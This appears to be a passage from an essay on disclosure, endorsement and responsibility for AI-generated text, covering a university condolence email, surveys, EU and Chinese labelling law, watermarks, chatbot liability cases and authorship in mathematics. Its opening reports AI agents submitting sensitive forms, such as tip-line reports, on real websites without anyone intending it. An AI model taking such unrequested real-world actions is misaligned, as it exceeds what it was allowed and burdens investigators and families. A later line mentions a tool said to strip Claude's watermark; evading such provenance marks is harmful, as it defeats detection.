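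Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unwanted behaviour, and reports that the cases it found had minimal impact. That is true of the consequences, but a tip line works only if the people who run it can assume that most senders think they have something to tell. The police made a related point, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". A submission that nobody meant takes up an investigator's time just as a malicious one does, and would raise a family's hopes just as much if they heard of it.

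### A condolence email from a university

After a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University in February 2023, an office for equity, diversity and inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the shooting and urged them to look after one another. A line at the end credited ChatGPT and cited the text as a "personal communication", the category academic writers use for letters and conversations with people. Students objected, and an associate dean apologised and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgement, according to the student newspaper *The Vanderbilt Hustler*.

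This is case B with an office in place of the friend. The staff chose the occasion and sent the email in the office's name, so the office was responsible for its content. Unlike the friend who pastes a note and keeps quiet, the office also told its readers what it had done, so the students can't have been complaining that the email deceived them. The source didn't make the advice worse either, since looking after one another is a good idea whoever or whatever suggests it.

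Students probably did not expect officials to write every word themselves either. Universities often have one person draft a letter that another signs, and few readers mind. But a human drafter has to spend some time thinking about frightened students, and the email was meant largely to show that somebody at the college had done so. The credit line removed that evidence. This fits the results for personal letters in the experiments on labels. But this is a single case, and students who were content with the email had little reason to write in.

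### What people say when asked

Surveys can show how widespread a view is if their questions define it clearly, but questions about the minds of chatbots often don't. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. They reported in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024) that about two thirds gave a rating above the minimum. Also in 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked US adults whether any existing AI system was sentient, and about one in five said yes. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues published that result in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on surveys of 3,500 people between 2021 and 2023.

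The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something might give it a rating of 10 and still answer no to a direct question. The first survey counted even a slight suspicion that ChatGPT was conscious as attributing some consciousness to it, so it doesn't show that two thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious. Both surveys are also old by the standards of chatbots. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings, so the figures could have risen as chatbots have spread since 2023. But people who already saw a mind in ChatGPT may have used it more.

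Neither question covers whether a chatbot means what it tells people. Someone could think that a chatbot has no experiences but does try to communicate, or that it has some dim experience but no idea what its sentences are for. To find out what people think about meaning, researchers could show them the reply "Your father was proud of you" from case C and ask who, if anyone, meant it. The choices could include the chatbot, the company and nobody.

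People's answers to such a question might still not match their behaviour. The bereaved woman could tell a pollster that a chatbot feels nothing, then thank it for its kindness and go to bed comforted. A poll couldn't show whether her thanks were mere habit, a pretence she hadn't noticed (which Magnus and colleagues think is possible), or a sign that she didn't quite believe what she had told the pollster.

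People agree more widely that they want to know whether AI made something. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. It found that 76 percent thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could. The blind experiments suggest that this doubt is justified.

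People's wish to know something doesn't show what they will do once they know it. Most of the newsreaders in Prajod and colleagues' study preferred the detailed notice, even though it lost the outlet subscribers. This may not be inconsistent, since people can want information that puts them off. Publishers who act on such polls will probably still lose some readers.

The Pew question also presents "AI" and "people" as alternatives, and it covers news photographs and private letters together. Someone who wants to know whether a video of a politician is real might not care whether a colleague used a chatbot for an email. The friend and an AI both contributed to the note in case B, and we can't tell from the answers how many people would want him to disclose that.

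## Laws, court rulings and professional rules on who stands behind a text

In Pew's survey, three quarters of Americans wanted to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a text. A reader who knows this may still not know whether anyone is responsible for the text or deserves credit for it. Separate rules cover these three questions. Labelling laws require disclosure that a machine produced a text, courts decide which person or company is responsible for it, and copyright offices and journals decide who counts as its author. Most of these rules can be applied without finding out what the text's maker meant.

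### Labels for machine-made text

The broadest labelling rules are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, pictures, audio and video so that software can detect the machine's involvement. Deployers, who use the systems in their work, must visibly label deepfakes and some published text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, and violations can cost a company 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is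 higher.

Generated text needs the visible label only if it is published to inform the public about a matter of public interest. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives as examples a generated summary of a news story about a town council and a storm warning on a weather service's social media page. The guidelines exclude fantasy novels, private correspondence and messages inside an organisation. Vanderbilt's condolence email would probably have needed no label if a European college had sent it to its students.

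Text on a public matter also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, and neither does review by another AI system. The exemption lapses if someone uses AI to change the substance after the review. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also publish a name and contact details where readers can easily find them. One of the Commission's examples of text that fails these conditions is a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed. Some of Dibia's reviewers thought they had bought roughly this kind of book. For text on public matters, a publisher in the EU can therefore replace the AI label with human review and a named party who is responsible for the text.

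The deployer's intention plays almost no part in the Commission's test for a deepfake, which is whether the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the people likely to see it. This is close to the definition of deception that covers hoverflies. Satirical deepfakes need only a discreet disclosure, but the satire has to be evident to the audience. A deepfake of a real clergyman delivering Defoe's pamphlet might well fail that condition, since many of Defoe's first readers thought the pamphlet was sincere.

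Anthropic and several other developers mark text with a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could equally well continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it, and anyone who has the key can later check whether the choices fit. In a simplified version with two equally good words at each such point, a text produced without the key would fit any one choice half the time, so

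P(all n choices fit by chance) = (1/2)ⁿ

With 40 choices, the probability is about one in a trillion. A ten-word condolence note might offer only three choices, which makes the probability one in eight, too high to count as evidence. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the experts who drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarks can harm the quality of very short texts.

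Even in a long text, a watermark can't separate what Claude wrote from what Claude heavily edited, and Anthropic states that the mark doesn't settle who the author is or who is legally responsible. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that proofreading alone could trigger the mark, but Anthropic wrote two days later that light corrections would often leave too little to detect. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards compares a watermark to a car's registration, which identifies the keeper but not who was driving at the time of an accident. She writes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that a watermark does not prove who wrote a text, who directed the prompts or "what their intentions are". If the friend's note were long enough to carry a watermark, the mark would look much the same whether he had pasted the draft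 unread or asked for help wording what the father told him at the wedding.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, give online platforms a larger role. Services that generate content must add a visible label where the content could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms then check what people upload. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata show it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only traces of AI generation. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but they must then label it themselves when they publish it. The measures have no exemption for text that a person has reviewed, however carefully.

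Some American state laws depend on intention. A 2018 California law forbids people to use a bot to sell something or influence a vote if they intend to mislead others about its artificial identity. In 2019, Texas defined an election deepfake as a video "created with the intent to deceive". Newer laws on companion chatbots don't require proof of a motive. Since January 2026, companies that run such chatbots in California have had to disclose that users are talking to AI whenever a reasonable person might believe otherwise. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours. This would help the bereaved woman if she spent an evening talking to a chatbot that wrote as her father. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, deals with labels on synthetic media, but as passed it covers pictures, video and audio, not text.

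### Companies that answer for a chatbot's words

After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. This was wrong, as another page on the site made clear, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

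Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customers reasonable care, the information was inaccurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The claim did not require that anyone at the airline meant to tell Moffatt about a 90-day limit, or that the chatbot asserted anything. The tribunal had to treat the output as inaccurate, which seems to assume that it meant something. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the output was false on its most natural interpretation, and the outcome would be the same.

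The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It would also do little for the bereaved woman in case C, because the law of negligent misrepresentation suits claims about fares much better than claims about feelings. She could hardly prove that "Your father was proud of you" was false, and she lost no money by believing it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of conversations with the app's characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the US Constitution protects the public's right to receive its chatbot's output, as it does for dialogue in video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was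 "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform's owners express anything when they let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. By that reasoning, speech requires a person who chose what to convey, and a company that sets only a character's general manner may not have chosen any particular sentence. The company's argument is closer to a reader-centred theory of meaning, because if the Constitution protects what people may hear, it shouldn't matter whether anyone meant it. The argument from intention protects the funeral home's dictated condolences but not most chatbot conversation, while the company's argument protects both.

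Conway also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under that approach, courts could hold a company liable for tuning a chatbot to sound sympathetic so that users keep typing, without deciding who was speaking. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether the output was speech.

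Legislators can also take responsibility for a machine's words by adopting them. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written a law from his 49-word prompt and that the 35-member council had passed it. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) use the case to argue against the common view that a law must express the intention of the authority that made it, and claim that people can create and interpret law without any intention behind it. The case supports only the weaker conclusion that legislators can enact a text none of them composed, because the councillors still intended to enact it. Rabanos and Spaić also describe a 2023 Massachusetts bill on AI, drafted with ChatGPT's help, which included a clause attributing any errors to "its human authors".

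### Who counts as an author

American copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court pointed to other parts of the statute, which base a copyright's length on the author's life and let it pass to the author's heirs. It also observed that joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and that machines don't intend anything. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2026.

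People who write prompts have a stronger claim to copyright than machines do, but it often fails. Although Jason Allen reported writing at least 624 prompts for his prize-winning picture, the US Copyright Office refused in 2023 to register it unless he disclaimed the parts that Midjourney had generated. The Office explained in 2025 that prompts alone usually convey ideas without controlling how the system expresses them. It does recognize copyright in a person's own text, edits and arrangement of generated material. By that standard, Stephen Marche could own the arrangement of *Death of an Author* but not a generated sentence he left unchanged. Vlaad's account of authorship allows a similar division of credit. A Beijing court was more generous in 2023 and protected an image because the user had chosen and refined the prompts.

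An author's intended meaning hardly matters in copyright law. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), an American appeals court said that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder, accidentally producing a new variation, "may adopt it as his and copyright it". Someone who keeps a chatbot's phrase because they like it seems to be in the same position, but the Copyright Office doesn't regard choosing one output from several as a creative act in itself. Unlike the chatbot user, the copyist made the variation by hand, even though it was an accident.

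Journals have another reason to exclude AI authors, which is that nobody can hold a language model responsible for the work. Duman and colleagues report that publishers agree on this position, which the Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that advises journals, set out in 2023. The people who put their names to a paper take on that responsibility. Duman and colleagues also note that some people respond by claiming generated text as their own, which the rules are supposed to prevent. A byline that lists only humans can therefore mislead readers about who wrote a paper, even though it correctly identifies who will answer for it.

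By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution by AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The same article describes a dispute over who should sign these papers. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of papers that Claude produces, OpenAI signs as a company, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reserves credit for humans. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities published the declaration in June, according to Leiden University (2026), and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names.

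A byline in mathematics usually credits someone for a result and identifies who will defend it. Listing Claude as the author shows where the argument came from, but Claude can't lose a job or a reputation if the proof fails. Listing OpenAI identifies a party that can answer for errors, but doesn't show whether anyone there understood the proof. Listing a person as the author of a machine's proof gives readers someone to question, but may credit that person for work they didn't do. Once a computer has checked the proof, the remaining dispute is mostly about credit.

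Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that evaluators discount everything standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and reward what remains, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the result. This would avoid rewarding people for typing out what a machine could do, but less of a mathematician's work would count with each new model, so credit would depend on what software could do in the year of the evaluation. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, doubts that any rule can protect human credit for long. Mathematicians cite the proofs they rely on directly but not the older proofs behind those, so as machine proofs multiply, human work will more often go uncited. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), cares less about who gets the credit. He thinks the goal should be to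 increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

### One condolence note with three disclosures

In case B, the friend could add "AI-generated" to the chatbot's note, or "drafted with AI and checked by me", or nothing.

| Disclosure | What it tells the woman about his sincerity | What it leaves open | Who would have to make it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
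| "AI-generated" | Almost nothing; only that a machine produced the words | Whether he read the note, believes it or is sorry | Not the friend. In the EU, publishers of unreviewed text on public matters; in China, people who post generated content online |
| "Drafted with AI and checked by me" | He read the note and accepts responsibility for it | Whether he feels what it expresses, and where the claim about her father came from | Not the friend. Many journals ask researchers for a similar statement |
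| None | Nothing explicit, though she will probably assume he chose the words | Whether he wrote the note, adapted it or pasted it unread | Nobody |

EU law doesn't require the friend to disclose that he used AI. He is acting in a purely personal capacity, so he doesn't have a deployer's duties. The Commission's example is somebody who puts deepfakes on a personal Christmas card. The friend's message is also private and isn't about a matter of public interest. The duty to reveal that someone is dealing with a machine doesn't apply either, because a person passes on the output. That would change if he told an AI agent to write to everyone at the funeral on his behalf. The Commission expects developers to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, so the woman would learn from the message itself that it came from a machine acting for the friend.

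The label "AI-generated" would be accurate if the friend had typed "condolence text, two lines" and pasted the result. It would mislead her if he had told the chatbot what her father said at the wedding, because she would probably think the pride was invented. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that the EU's optional icons include a separate one for fully AI-generated content. That icon would help to distinguish the two notes, but none of the icons shows whether the friend is sorry.

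"Checked by me" suits a fact better than a feeling. The friend sending the condolence note can check that her father said he was proud, but he only has to ask himself whether he is sorry, and saying he "checked" his condolences sounds bureaucratic. If true, the phrase does at least mean that he didn't paste in the note unread. Saying nothing about how the note was written is not in itself a false statement. But if he never read the draft, he lets her believe that he had thought about her, and that belief is much of what the note is for.

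A more specific disclosure would serve her better than any of these. Guo recommends that mathematicians describe AI use by function, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, instead of advertising a product. Kretschmer does this in *On AI Disclosures* (2026), reporting that a chatbot found and checked facts and supplied words that Kretschmer could define but not recall, and that a human did all of the writing. The friend could similarly write, "A chatbot helped me with the wording, but your father told me this himself." She would then know that the friend had heard this firsthand. But few people would want to explain their use of AI in a condolence note, and a longer explanation would make the message more about him.

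### Disclosing the machine or endorsing the text

The case for disclosing that a text came from a machine is that readers need to know this to decide how far to rely on it. Kretschmer thinks journals must urgently require detailed disclosures to keep mathematics trustworthy. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened every new paper in two fields during one week in September and recorded whether it had a statement about AI. De Bie also wrote to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods. In research, a method is part of the evidence, so readers who don't know the method can't fully judge the result.

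The objection to disclosure is that it penalises honest people. In experiments, people who admit to using AI at work lose others' trust, and those who say nothing usually keep it. Rosário kept quiet about using AI until his law had passed because, he said, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote" otherwise. Edwards expects ordinary people to comply with labelling duties and unscrupulous ones to evade them, as happened with mandatory labels on spam. The developer Guillaume Meyer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

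Part of the penalty comes from a mistake about people who say nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 friends send condolences. Fifty write their own, and 45 of those are sincere. Of the 50 who use a chatbot, 25 admit it, and 20 of those are sincere. The other 25 hide it, and 15 of those are sincere. A recipient can't tell the hidden users from the people who wrote their own notes, so

sincere among those who disclose = 20/25 = 80 percent

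sincere among those who say nothing = (45 + 15)/(50 + 25) = 80 percent

A recipient would be wrong here to trust silent friends more than those who disclose using AI, because she would be assuming that none of the silent friends used it. As more people use chatbots without mentioning it, silence becomes weaker evidence that a friend wrote a note without AI. Once recipients notice this, people who disclose should lose less trust.

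A legal duty to disclose would remove the penalty only if regulators could enforce it. They can inspect and fine companies, but they can't inspect people's phones, and short messages carry no reliable mark of AI use. Mandatory labels therefore make more sense for a company's chatbot than for private letters, and EU law roughly follows this distinction.

Others would have people endorse a text instead of disclosing that they used AI. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) treats a model's outputs as proposals that should guide action only after an accountable person has evaluated and adopted them. The EU's exemption for reviewed text is a legal version of this idea. Everyone would have to endorse their texts, whatever tools they used, so people who admit to using AI wouldn't be singled out. Endorsement also makes dishonesty easier to identify. If a friend pastes a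 note without reading it and says nothing, he hasn't lied to the woman about how he wrote it, but he has lied if he adds "I have read this and I mean every word."

Endorsement is a weak assurance because it takes almost no effort. People sign things they haven't read, and a reader can't see whether a review took an hour or a second. The EU deals with this by defining what a review must include, and a regulator can ask a newspaper for evidence that one took place. Journal editors have a harder job because AI has made papers quick to produce, but referees still need time to check them, and an author's signature doesn't give them that time. Schwitzgebel rejects AI-written papers because expert authorship helps readers decide what deserves their attention, and that reason would still hold even if every author sincerely endorsed every sentence.

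Endorsement also hides where a claim came from, so it doesn't solve TsviBT's problem of false witnesses. Two relatives can sincerely endorse a chatbot's sentence about the father's pride even if neither heard him say it.
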